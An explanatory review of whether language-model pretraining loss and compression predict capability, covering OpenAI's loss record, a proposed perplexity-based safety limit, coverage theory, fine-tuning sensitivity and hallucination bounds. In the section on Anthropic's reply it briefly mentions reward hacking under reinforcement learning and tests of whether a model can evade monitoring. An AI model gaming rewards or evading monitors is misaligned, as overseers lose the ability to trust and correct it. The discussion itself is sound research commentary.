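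The researchers therefore briefly trained every model on 4,995 examples in the right format, taken from sources the models had probably seen. StarCoder2-3B then failed in this way only once. The test covered writing, repairing and explaining code, and predicting what it does, in several programming languages. After this training, the logarithm of the average score had a correlation of −0.956 with bits per character.

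When the logarithm of the score follows a straight line, each equal saving in bits multiplies the score by the same factor. For example, if saving 0.1 bits per character raises a score from 20% to 30%, saving another 0.1 raises it to 45%. If the score itself followed a straight line, it would rise to only 40%. Xuyang and colleagues suggest that Huang's team saw a stretch of this curve so short that it looked straight.

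The researchers report a typical error of 0.057 for the logarithmic fit and 0.115 for the linear one. The first is an error in the logarithm of the score, so the two may not be in the same units. The curve can't be the general law either, because two more steps in the example would take the score past 100%. Fits for individual tasks were clearly worse than for the average, and the fit for SQL, the database language, was poor. The researchers concede that they can't yet calculate a model's score accurately from its compression.

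### Compressing last month's text

*Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) ranks base models by how well they compress newly published text, because benchmark questions leak into training data and text that doesn't exist yet can't. Its July 2026 collection has 7,000 samples of fiction, news, encyclopedia articles, scientific papers and code. The score is the compressed size, excluding the model's weights, as a percentage of the original size. Models may still have seen copies of some texts, and the collection has to be replaced regularly.

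Among 80 models, those that compressed scientific papers and code better also tended to answer more MMLU questions correctly. The rank correlation was −0.884, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.942 to −0.783. This extends the 2024 result to more models and newer text, but covers only one benchmark.

A curve based only on the number of parameters explained 91.5% of the variation in compression. Larger models also tend to answer more questions correctly, so the correlation between compression and MMLU scores may partly reflect size. Tan and colleagues don't report how strong the correlation is among models of equal size.

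They did look for such leftover differences between kinds of text. Models that did better than expected on scientific papers usually also did better than expected on code (correlation 0.838), as did news and fiction (0.812). There was no relation between code and news (−0.015). The paper describes the expected value in two ways, as based on model size and as based on the overall score. Which model compresses better depends on the text. For example, Gemma-4-31B is better than Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on news (7.46% against 8.25%) but worse on mathematics papers (5.98% against 5.78%).

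The ranking of models also depends on the length of the text. RWKV7-G1J-7.2B, a recurrent model, slightly outperformed the transformer Qwen3-8B near the beginning of scientific papers. Beyond the first 16 kilobytes it was 0.37 percentage points worse, which a ranking based on short samples would not show.

### OpenAI's record

Companies rarely publish the losses of their best models. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released a record of the company's losses since GPT-3.5. It gives log-perplexity, or log-loss per token, on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the models didn't train on. Pachocki linked several loss levels to abilities that appeared at those levels.

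| Log-perplexity | Model | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation, the basis of the first ChatGPT |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | Useful chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps |
| Below 0.8 | Later models | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | A later model | Solutions to open mathematical problems, one after another |
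| 0.68 to 0.70 | Not yet reached | Expected to be transformative, but unknown |

Reducing the loss from 0.99 to 0.76 makes the compressed code 23% shorter. The record leaves out GPT-2, which could write coherent paragraphs, and GPT-3, which could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. Pachocki considers those two models' loss on code a poor guide to their general ability because of the data they were trained on.

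The decline has sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from the AI evaluator METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out an internal model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.76 to the window between 0.70 and 0.68 would take about five to six months at the newer rate, compared with about three years at the older one.

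The ratio of 7.1 depends on how the slow period is described. GPT-4's loss was 0.08 lower than GPT-3.5's, and loss then barely changed for most of the next three years, so one line through the whole period fits neither part well. The fast period is also short. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to automation, although AI has helped design the newest models.

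Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the record as evidence against the common view that next-token prediction training had stopped producing gains. The record supports this reading for OpenAI, and Anthropic's loss curve, published in December, also falls over time.

### The proposal for shared limits

Pachocki wants AI companies to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would commit not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to the current monitoring of models' written reasoning. He also wants common rules for evaluating models at new levels and for challenging the arguments that they are safe. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, he did not set a first limit or a date.

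One reason to use loss is that other measures become less informative as models improve. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, describes how METR estimates the length of the software tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a human programmer would need. For Claude Opus 4.6 the estimate was 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. Loss still falls when prediction improves slightly, even if a model already passes every test, and researchers can measure the change without inventing new tasks.

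Loss also captures improvements that a limit on computing power would miss. If a company finds a more efficient training method, its next model can be much better with the same number of chips. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote METR's analysis, called perplexity a natural measure for limits of this kind, in remarks Zvi Mowshowitz collected on the blog thezvi. Researchers can also measure a base model's loss before any further training, which gives them an early estimate of what the finished model may be able to do.

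### Equal losses, unequal abilities

The main objection to using loss as a measure of capability is that language models now improve greatly after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. This can teach the model to reason at length before answering, but the base model's loss stays the same.

Kaplan (2026) raised this objection in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to OpenAI. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the reply, gives the numbers. The ability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

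| Model | Log-perplexity | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss fell by 0.002. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less, so a limit on how low the loss could go would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning.

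OpenAI's loss stayed nearly flat for longer than these examples suggest. Mowshowitz points out that it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that time came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. GPT-4.5, a larger model, was the exception, and many people found it disappointing, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

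Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress on three of four measures sped up around the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth, based on programming tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, improved steadily. Companies were using more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer in the same months, so the timing can't show which change mattered most. Still, ability accelerated on most measures while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that one number tracks general intelligence.

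Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning raises ability without lowering perplexity. He argues that training on next-token prediction creates a model's abilities and later methods bring them out. For example, GPT-4 could benefit from written reasoning, which encouraged OpenAI to train models to reason this way. On this view, GPT-4o and o3 began with similar potential, and o3's training brought out more of it.

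This may be true, but it makes the claim hard to test. If a model does badly, its potential may be low, or nobody may have found the right way to bring it out. What the finished model can do also matters for a safety limit. Pachocki's proposal includes other measurements, so reinforcement learning is a reason to add a measure of finished models, not necessarily to drop loss.

Kaplan sees further problems with a limit on loss. Companies might rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue a high score instead of doing the task. They could also look for better training methods while they wait. A company might keep its measured loss high by moving useful data from the first stage of training to a later one. Pachocki himself writes that the line between the stages can blur.

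As alternatives, Kaplan suggests benchmarks for finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors working inside companies. He also suggests tracking how much AI speeds up research, and having companies wait before they use a new model internally to help build the next one.

### Different tokenizers and test sets

Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's code and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, said the numbers are directly comparable because both companies use the same tokenizer. But the comparison required OpenAI to give Microsoft access to a private test set, which he called a special case. For wider comparisons he suggested bits per byte, though even that depends somewhat on the tokenizer.

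Tokenizers may also distort OpenAI's own record. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used an older tokenizer than GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart doesn't correct for the change. If the new tokenizer divides the same code into 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 per token equals 0.859 per old token, and its improvement over GPT-4 is about 0.05 instead of less than 0.01. Part of the flat stretch could therefore be an artefact of the new tokenizer. The change would not explain the equal losses of GPT-4o, o1 and o3, which all came after it.

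Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, suspects that the shape of the chart may come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small. A small set can be enough for some purposes. In the 2024 study, the correlation with benchmark scores stopped improving once the sample reached about 3 million characters, but those characters came from many websites. Code from one company repeats the same libraries, names and habits, so a model may improve on it by learning conventions that are useful nowhere else.

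A test set that every company could use would have to be public, and future models might then train on it. Newly published text avoids this problem but changes with each round of testing, so scores from different years aren't strictly comparable. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* adds that companies train on different mixtures of data. A model with less code in its training would look weak on OpenAI's test even if it were equally good at everything else.

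These difficulties matter less when comparing models from one company, tested on the same data with the same tokenizer. Mowshowitz therefore thinks companies should publish their own curves even if nobody can yet compare them across companies.

### The unknown floor

Nobody knows the entropy of OpenAI's code, so nobody knows how much of the loss on it better prediction could still remove. If the entropy were 0.50, lowering the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 23% of that removable part. If it were 0.65, the same drop would remove 55%. Pachocki expects that as models' loss approaches the entropy, smaller improvements in perplexity will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence.

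One way to estimate the floor is to plot loss against model size and see where the curve levels off. Tan and colleagues fitted

compressed size (%) = 3.200 × P^(−0.290) + 5.328,

where P is the number of parameters in billions. The first term shrinks towards zero as models grow, which leaves 5.3% of the original size, or 0.43 bits per byte. When they used only the 20 models that no smaller or equally large model beat, the floor dropped to 5.0%.

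For English fiction, the fitted floor is 6.0%, or 0.48 bits per byte. Gemma-4-31B, the best model on that text, reaches 9.17%, or 0.73 bits. The floor is a long extrapolation, since the same curve puts even a trillion-parameter model at about 8.1%. It is also below Shannon's lower bound of 0.6 bits per letter, obtained from his human subject. The two don't necessarily conflict, because his alphabet was smaller and the models had far more context, up to 3,584 tokens.

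Any single estimate of the floor depends on how much context the models have. On scientific papers, the compressed size for Qwen3-8B was 1.7 percentage points smaller between 16 and 32 kilobytes into a document than between 1 and 2 kilobytes, so a floor fitted to short samples is too high for longer ones. The fit also describes only what happens as models of the present kinds get larger. Better training methods or data could lower the whole curve, including its floor, without changing the entropy of the text. The 5.3% estimate is therefore better read as a forecast for models like the 80 in the study than as a measurement of the entropy of language.

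### What a correlation can show

If a new base model resembles those in the 2024 study, how well it compresses text gives a good estimate of its benchmark scores. The estimate works whether or not better compression causes higher scores, as long as the two remain correlated.

Loss and ability may stop improving together when companies improve models in a new way. Larger models, more computation and better data have all lowered loss and raised ability, so a correlation can't show whether lowering loss in some other way would bring the same abilities. Training on more of OpenAI's code, for instance, would lower the loss on OpenAI's test without making a model much better at biology. Mowshowitz raises a similar doubt about the link between 0.76 and the mathematical results, and asks how much of the correlation exists because everything improves over time. This is less of a problem for the 2024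 study, which compared models released within little more than a year. But its models differed widely in size, which affects loss and scores in the same way.

The levels in OpenAI's table are weaker evidence than the correlations. They come from one company's models in order of release, and Pachocki matched abilities to levels after seeing both. He writes that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which level, and Yudkowsky made the same point as a criticism. The record therefore gives reason to expect something new at 0.70 but no way to predict what it will be. Specific predictions written down before a model reaches that level would be a much better test.

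Experiments can separate the effects of data and training recipes, which a comparison of finished models can't. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a published training recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained models on combinations of the two with fixed amounts of computation, changing either the data or the recipe while keeping the other the same. At the largest amount of computation, the better data had the same effect as a 12-fold increase in computation, and the better recipes had the same effect as a 3.7-fold increase.

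The experiment compared models by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, not by loss. A model trained on text that resembles the test set has an advantage in loss, so loss on a fixed test set isn't a fair way to compare models trained on different data. This is a serious limitation if data are the main source of progress, as they were here. However, the experiment was very small. Its largest budget was 10¹⁹ operations, while Kaplan puts most Claude models released in 2026 below 10²⁶, a limit ten million times higher.

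A direct test of loss as a measure of ability would be to train models to the same loss in different ways. One could be small and trained for a long time, another large and trained briefly on the same data, and a third trained on different text. All would then get the same further training and take the same tests. If their scores matched, ability could be predicted mostly from loss, however a model had reached it. If they didn't, the differences would show how much ability depends on size or data at a given loss. The chess experiment described earlier is slight evidence that the scores may not match, because the model trained with positions before moves had the higher loss but was better at judging who was ahead.

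## From low loss to good outputs: sequence length, coverage and further training

Log-loss is an average over single tokens, but people judge a model by whole responses. One wrong token can ruin a thousand-token proof, and a tiny excess loss per token adds up over a long response. Base models with the same loss can also perform differently after the same further training.

### How errors add up

Suppose a model's log-loss is 0.01 nats per token above the entropy of its source. Over a 1,000-token response, the KL divergence is then 10 nats. The model typically assigns a response drawn from the source e⁻¹⁰, or about one 22,000th, of the probability that the source assigns it.

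Pinsker's inequality is the standard way to turn a KL divergence into a statement about outputs:

TV(p, q) ≤ √(KL(p ‖ q) / 2).

TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to any event. With a KL divergence of 0.02 it is at most 0.1, so if 90% of the source's responses are correct, at least 80% of the model's are too. With a KL divergence of 10 the bound is 2.24, which guarantees nothing, because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. At 0.01 nats per token, the bound reaches 1 at 200 tokens. A later bound by Bretagnolle and Huber, √(1 − exp(−KL)), is always below 1, but for a KL divergence of 10 it is at least 0.99995.

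Outputs can still be good without a guarantee. For example, two models that both have a KL divergence of about 10 can write very differently. The first gives every response about 1/22,000 of its true probability and puts the rest on nonsense, so it nearly always writes nonsense. The second gives 99% of responses almost exactly the right probability and the remaining 1% only e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of theirs, which contributes 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 to the divergence. It writes almost exactly as the source does, except that it almost never produces that 1%.

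### The coverage profile

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, use a measure that tells these two models apart. For a source p and a model q, the coverage profile is

Cov_N = the probability that p(y | x) / q(y | x) ≥ N,

where x is a prompt and y a complete response drawn from the source. It is the share of the source's responses to which the model gives at most 1/N of their true probability, so lower is better. At N = 100, it is 100% for the first model and 1% for the second. KL divergence is the average of log(p/q), while the coverage profile counts how often that same quantity is large.

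N is also the number of responses a model writes in best-of-N sampling, where a checker, such as a program that tests computer code, picks the best one. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of writing a correct response, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but the chance of getting at least one correct response is 63% with 1,000 attempts and about 95% with 3,000. If the chance is one in a billion, no practical number of attempts will help. Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to succeed.

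The source has to contain good responses. Suppose 10% of the source's responses to a task are correct, and the model fails to cover 0.5% of all the source's responses at N = 100. The uncovered responses might all be correct, so something like 1,000 attempts could still fail 5% of the time. Reinforcement learning presumably needs coverage too, since it can only strengthen responses that the model sometimes produces. There is evidence that current methods fail without coverage, but how much they need is unknown.

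A small KL divergence guarantees good coverage through the bound

Cov_N ≤ KL / log(N/e).

Each uncovered response adds at least log N to the average, so there can't be many of them. The e in the bound allows for responses that are more probable under the model than under the source, which lower the average. With a KL divergence of 10 and N = 100, the bound is 2.77, which is again vacuous. It falls below 1 only when N exceeds about 60,000, and it falls to 50% at 1.3 billion attempts. If the response is twice as long, the bound doesn't fall below 1 until 1.3 billion attempts. No formula based on KL divergence alone can do much better, because the bound is tight for some pairs of source and model.

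### Why next-token training favours coverage

Coverage can be good even when the KL divergence is infinite. Suppose a source outputs 1 with probability 0.001 and otherwise 0, and a model uses the frequencies in its training data as its probabilities. With 100 training examples, there is a 90% chance that the data contain no 1. The model then gives 1 a probability of zero, so its KL divergence is infinite. This can happen with any finite number of examples, so the expected KL divergence is always infinite. But the model misses only an outcome that occurs once in 1,000 times, so Cov_N is 0.001 however large N is. With 10,000 examples, the model's estimate of the probability of a 1 is usually more than half the true value, and then Cov_N is zero even for N = 2.

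Chen and colleagues prove that something similar holds for sequence models in general. Suppose the training data consist of a million responses, and a candidate model fails to cover 1% of them at N = 1,000. On each of these 10,000 responses, its loss exceeds that of the true probabilities by at least log 1,000 = 6.9 nats, or 69,000 nats in total. To fit the data best, the model would have to make up this deficit on the other responses. But a model can beat the true probabilities only by luck, and the chance of beating them by k nats falls roughly as e⁻ᵏ. A gain of 69,000 nats becomes plausible only if training chooses among roughly e⁶⁹⁰⁰⁰ models, which is about the number of possible 100,000-bit descriptions. The same kind of counting argument links short descriptions to generalisation.

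The length of the responses doesn't enter this argument, because the lead is a total over the data set. The proof only has to show that models with poor coverage fit the data badly, not how badly. KL divergence includes the full size of every failure, which can grow with length. For one family of sequence models with a single parameter, the researchers prove that any method of choosing a model from the family can, with a probability of at least 25%, give a KL divergence of H/4n or more, where H is the number of tokens per response and n is the number of training examples. Their guarantee for coverage in such models depends on H only through its logarithm. Part of the guarantee also improves as N grows, but the rest reflects rare responses missing from the data, like the 1s in the coin example, and may not improve.

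The theorem assumes that one of the candidate models matches the source exactly and that training finds the best fit. Chen and colleagues analysed a single pass of SGD through the data, for models with fixed features, and found that a dependence on length returned. Some prompts produce gradients that grow with the length of the response, so training has to take steps that are too small for other prompts. Limiting the size of each update removes the problem in theory. The researchers speculate that Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, has a similar benefit.

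### Lower divergence, worse coverage

Even when training improves coverage overall, the checkpoint with the lowest loss may not have the best coverage. Chen and colleagues trained small transformers to find paths through graphs with eight intermediate layers of four nodes. In two of these layers, both an even-numbered and an odd-numbered node led onwards, so every graph had four valid paths. At these two layers, the correct path used the node whose parity matched the layer's number in 90% of graphs and the other node in the remaining 10%. Which rule applied depended on the combined parity of half the graph's nodes, which was too hard for the models to learn during fine-tuning.

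KL divergence fell throughout fine-tuning, while coverage improved at first and got worse in the second half. Coverage was best when the model handled both kinds of graph about equally well. After that, the model lowered its loss further by favouring the common kind at the expense of the rare one.

Two idealised models show why this can hurt. If a model can't tell the graphs apart, it can give each rule's path a probability of 50%, or give 90% to the common rule's path and 10% to the rare rule's path.

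| | 50% and 50% | 90% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, nats | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Cov_5 | 0% | 10% |
| Correct with one attempt | 50% | 82% |
| Correct path found in five attempts | 96.9% | 94.1% |

The model with the lower divergence is much better when it gets only one attempt and slightly worse when it gets five. The best checkpoint therefore depends on how people will use it.

In the experiment, KL divergence and coverage predicted best-of-N success about equally well for small N, but coverage predicted it better for large N. In practice, nobody knows the source's true probabilities, so coverage can't be measured directly. Chen and colleagues use a tournament between checkpoints. They compare each checkpoint with every other one and compute the share of held-out responses to which the other checkpoint gives at least N times as much probability. They then take the largest share for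 each checkpoint and choose the checkpoint for which it is smallest. The checkpoints chosen this way did better at best-of-N than the checkpoint with the lowest KL divergence.

They also varied the length of the paths from 8 to 24 intermediate layers, using data that included a few graphs too hard for the model to learn. The final KL divergence grew in proportion to the length, but the final coverage hardly changed.

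### Near-zero perplexity on a wrong answer

Averaging can also hide an error completely. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026), Veličković, Barbero and colleagues at Google DeepMind prove this for copying strings of bits. Suppose a transformer copies every prefix of some infinite string correctly and with high confidence. Then for every sufficiently long prefix, there is another string of the same length that the model copies incorrectly, even though its log-perplexity is almost the same on both. If the model is practically certain of the first string, its log-perplexity on the string it gets wrong approaches zero.

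The proof relies on an earlier result that changing a small enough fraction of a transformer's input hardly changes its output. When one bit of a very long string is flipped, the model still writes the original string, so it gets that bit wrong. If it gave the correct bit a probability of one in a million, the loss on that bit would be 13.8 nats, or 0.0014 nats per bit averaged over 10,000 bits. The theorem assumes that the model always picks the most probable symbol, that its probabilities never reach exactly zero, and that it represents positions the way most current models do.

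Veličković and colleagues tested a small transformer trained to copy and an ordinary language model, Gemma 3 4B, on strings of zeros and strings of zeros ending in a 1. As the strings got longer, the chance of copying the final 1 fell sharply, while the log-perplexities of the two kinds of string moved closer together. Gemma's results were noisier, partly because it sometimes predicted the end of the line too early.

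The less accurate of two models can also have the lower perplexity when there is only one token to predict. If a model answers yes-or-no questions with 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, its log-loss is 0.67 nats. A model that is right 80% of the time but always 99% confident has a log-loss of 0.93 nats, because its loss on each wrong answer is 4.6 nats. With 80% confidence, the same answers would have a log-loss of only 0.50 nats. The second model's higher loss correctly reflects its overconfidence, but is misleading as a measure of accuracy.

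This happened when the researchers trained a transformer to tell whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. Across checkpoints, loss and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94 on new strings of up to 16 bits, the lengths used in training. On 128-bit strings, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate checkpoint had one of the worst perplexities.

### Equal loss before further training

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, ran a small version of the equal-loss comparison suggested earlier. They trained networks to fill in missing words in sentences from an artificial grammar. Because they knew the grammar, they could calculate the lowest possible loss, which was 3.196 nats. They then tested how well a linear classifier could identify the grammar's hidden symbols from each network's internal representations.

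| Source of the representations | Loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to make the tasks harder | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| The true word probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The last row represents a network that acts as a giant lookup table and passes on only the correct probabilities. It has a perfect loss but the worst results, so the ordinary network's representations contained something useful beyond its predictions. Among networks with almost the same loss, larger ones also did better than smaller ones, by 2.0 to 6.9 percentage points on three kinds of artificial data.

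The networks that did better lay in flatter regions, where changing the weights raises the loss less. Liu and colleagues prove that SGD drifts towards such regions once it has reached the lowest loss. The loss of real language models never gets that close to the entropy of their data, so the experiment shows that networks with equal loss can perform differently, but not how large the differences are in practice.

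### When longer pretraining hurts

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found a case where a stronger base model performed worse than a weaker one after both were fine-tuned. They fine-tuned checkpoints of the billion-parameter model OLMo-1B to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. Afterwards, it scored up to 3% lower on a test of instruction following and about 2% lower on science questions, roughly level with a checkpoint trained on half as much text. The effect did not appear in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

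Springer and colleagues attribute the decline to growing sensitivity. Fine-tuning moves the weights, and for small movements

rise in the original loss ≈ ½ × (distance moved)² × curvature,

where curvature measures how sharply the loss bends upwards in the direction of the movement. If two models have the same loss but one has four times the curvature, the same change to the weights does four times the damage. In small models, adding random noise of a fixed size raised perplexity more the longer the models had been trained. Eventually this outweighed what the extra training had gained.

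The OLMo checkpoints also differed in learning rate, the size of the training steps, which developers usually reduce during pretraining. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, confirmed that later checkpoints forget more, but attributed this to the falling learning rate rather than to the amount of text alone. In SmolLM3-3B, which was trained at a constant rate until near the end, sensitivity stayed flat until the rate dropped, then rose sharply, as did forgetting. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. Springer's team had also found the effect in small models that all finished with a learning rate of zero, so the final rate can't be the whole explanation, though longer runs also spend more steps at low rates.

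Changing the learning rate schedule on purpose is a stronger test. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained models with and without the final reduction in learning rate and compared each result with the best of the usual schedules.

| Constant learning rate | Pretraining loss | Average score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
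| 1 billion parameters | 0.071 higher | 0.3 points higher |
| 8 billion parameters | 0.127 higher | 1.1 points higher |

The gains are small, but developers would normally reject both models because of their higher losses. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* likewise reports that the best of nine base models before fine-tuning was not always the best afterwards. A record of base-model losses like OpenAI's can't show these reversals.

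*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about curvature. At every step, their training method first moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss and then calculates the update from there, which steers training towards flat regions. In a 60-million-parameter model trained this way, fine-tuning on computer code raised the pretraining loss by 0.1 instead of 0.5, and the model learned the code equally well. The advantage remained when they compared base models with equal pretraining losses. In a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo, using the method only in a late stage of training reduced forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics.

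It also reduced by 40% the damage from rounding the weights to 4 bits. So if two models have the same log-loss, the one whose weights can be stored in fewer bits may also keep more of its abilities through further training.

### What a better statistic can repair

None of this is a good reason to stop training on log-loss. If Chen and colleagues' theorem applies reasonably well to real networks, minimising the loss produces coverage even when the value of the loss guarantees nothing about whole responses. Much of the trouble comes from reducing all the log-probabilities to a single per-token average. In the copying example, the average is 0.0014 nats, but the sum over the string is at least 13.8 nats, so the model gives the correct copy a probability of at most one in a million. In the coverage profile, that is a failure for every N up to a million.

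Coverage can also be too strict a measure when many derivations lead to the same answer, because a model that never writes the source's derivation may still reach the answer by another. For such tasks, Chen and colleagues suggest measuring coverage of final answers, although this requires adding up the probabilities of all the derivations that reach each answer.

No statistic of a model's predictions can reveal failures that come from its weights. The lookup table in the 2022 experiment has perfect coverage for every N because it gives every word its true probability, yet its representations were the least useful. A sharp model and a flat one can also make identical predictions until fine-tuning changes their weights. Researchers can tell them apart before fine-tuning only by disturbing the weights, for example by adding noise or rounding them, and measuring how much the log-loss rises.

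## What log-loss and description length say about behaviour

We can predict some of a model's mistakes from its training objective alone. Next-token training rewards a model for assigning accurate probabilities to ordinary text. The model should therefore be more accurate when the correct output is probable text than when it is improbable, even on tasks with only one right answer, where probability shouldn't matter.

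### Probable answers are easier

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, derived this prediction from Bayes' rule:

P(output given input) is proportional to P(input given output) × P(output).

A shift cipher, for example, moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so only one message fits the code. The first factor, how well a message fits the code, should then determine the answer. But a network estimates that factor imperfectly and gives some probability to messages that almost fit, so the second factor, how likely the message is in ordinary text, can change the answer. Suppose the network's estimate of the first factor is 19 times as high for the correct but unusual word as for a similar common word. If the common word is 40 times as likely in ordinary text, the network will give the wrong word about twice the probability of the correct one.

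"Embers of Autoregression" tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, most of which a short fixed procedure can solve. The researchers took 100 sentences from a news site, replaced some words with unlikely but grammatical ones, and then shuffled the words to make the text even less probable. They also compared common tasks with rare ones of equal difficulty. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy.

| Task | More probable case | Less probable case |
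|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift cipher, by probability of the answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing the order of words, by probability of the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin, common or rare version | 42% | 23% |
| Encoding into a cipher, by probability of the input | 21% | 11% |

Ignorance of spelling can't explain the cipher results, because GPT-4 correctly spelled 99.9% of 1,000 words that its tokenizer treats as single tokens. McCoy and colleagues claim that some problems are harder for these models than others, not that the models can't solve them. Their experiments also confirmed their prediction that the probability of the input would matter less than that of the answer.

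A year later, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested an early version of o1, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. They thought this training might remove the effect. o1 did much better overall, but its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It was almost as accurate on rare tasks as on common ones. For instance, it formed acronyms from second letters as reliably as from first letters. The difference between common and rare tasks returned when the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that begin with "i". On some tasks, o1 was equally accurate on both versions but wrote far more reasoning tokens for the rare one.

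This is a good record for a theory of behaviour, because the researchers derived the direction of the effects before measuring them. But the theory doesn't give the size of the effects, and they can show up in accuracy only on problems where a model still makes mistakes.

### Why a calibrated predictor states falsehoods

Suppose a network has learned how obituaries are written but has no information about one person's birthday. It gets the lowest expected loss by giving each date a probability of about 1/365. These probabilities are calibrated, which means that events given a probability of p happen a fraction p of the time. But if the network writes an obituary by sampling from them, the date will be wrong about 364 times out of 365. It could avoid the error by writing "date unknown", but real obituaries give a date, so moving 99% of the probability to "unknown" would add ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats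 to the loss on each date.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turn this into a general bound. They divide plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assume that the training text contains no errors. They then use the model as a classifier. Half the test statements come from the training distribution and half are random errors, and the classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. For a model without prompts, the bound is

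error rate of generated text ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

The term δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of training text that exceeds the threshold and the share of the model's own output that does.

A classifier can fail by accepting false statements or by rejecting valid ones. If it accepts many false statements, each has a probability above 1/|E|, and together they make up a large share of what the model writes. If it rejects many valid ones, calibration implies that much of the model's output consists of low-probability statements, nearly all of which are false when errors far outnumber valid statements.

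Log-loss training tends to make δ small. Suppose we multiply the probabilities of all statements above the threshold by a common factor, then rescale so that all probabilities sum to one. The slope of the loss with respect to this factor has magnitude δ when the factor is 1. If δ is not zero, changing the factor slightly in one direction lowers the loss, so training should make that adjustment if the network can represent it.

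For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the bound depends on how many of them occur only once in the training data. Alan Turing showed that the share of observations seen once estimates the probability that the next observation will be new. With 100 million training examples, 20% of which are facts that appear once, and 364 wrong answers per question, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least about 18% minus δ, with probability at least 99%. Some efficient learning method provably comes close to this limit.

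The theorem for arbitrary facts assumes that correct answers are random and independent, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that questions come from the same distribution in training and testing. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when training data contain mistakes or facts have several wordings. The mathematics depends little on whether statements are true. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version by Kalai and Vempala defines a fact as anything the source of the documents could produce. By that definition, a model that repeats a myth from its training text isn't hallucinating.

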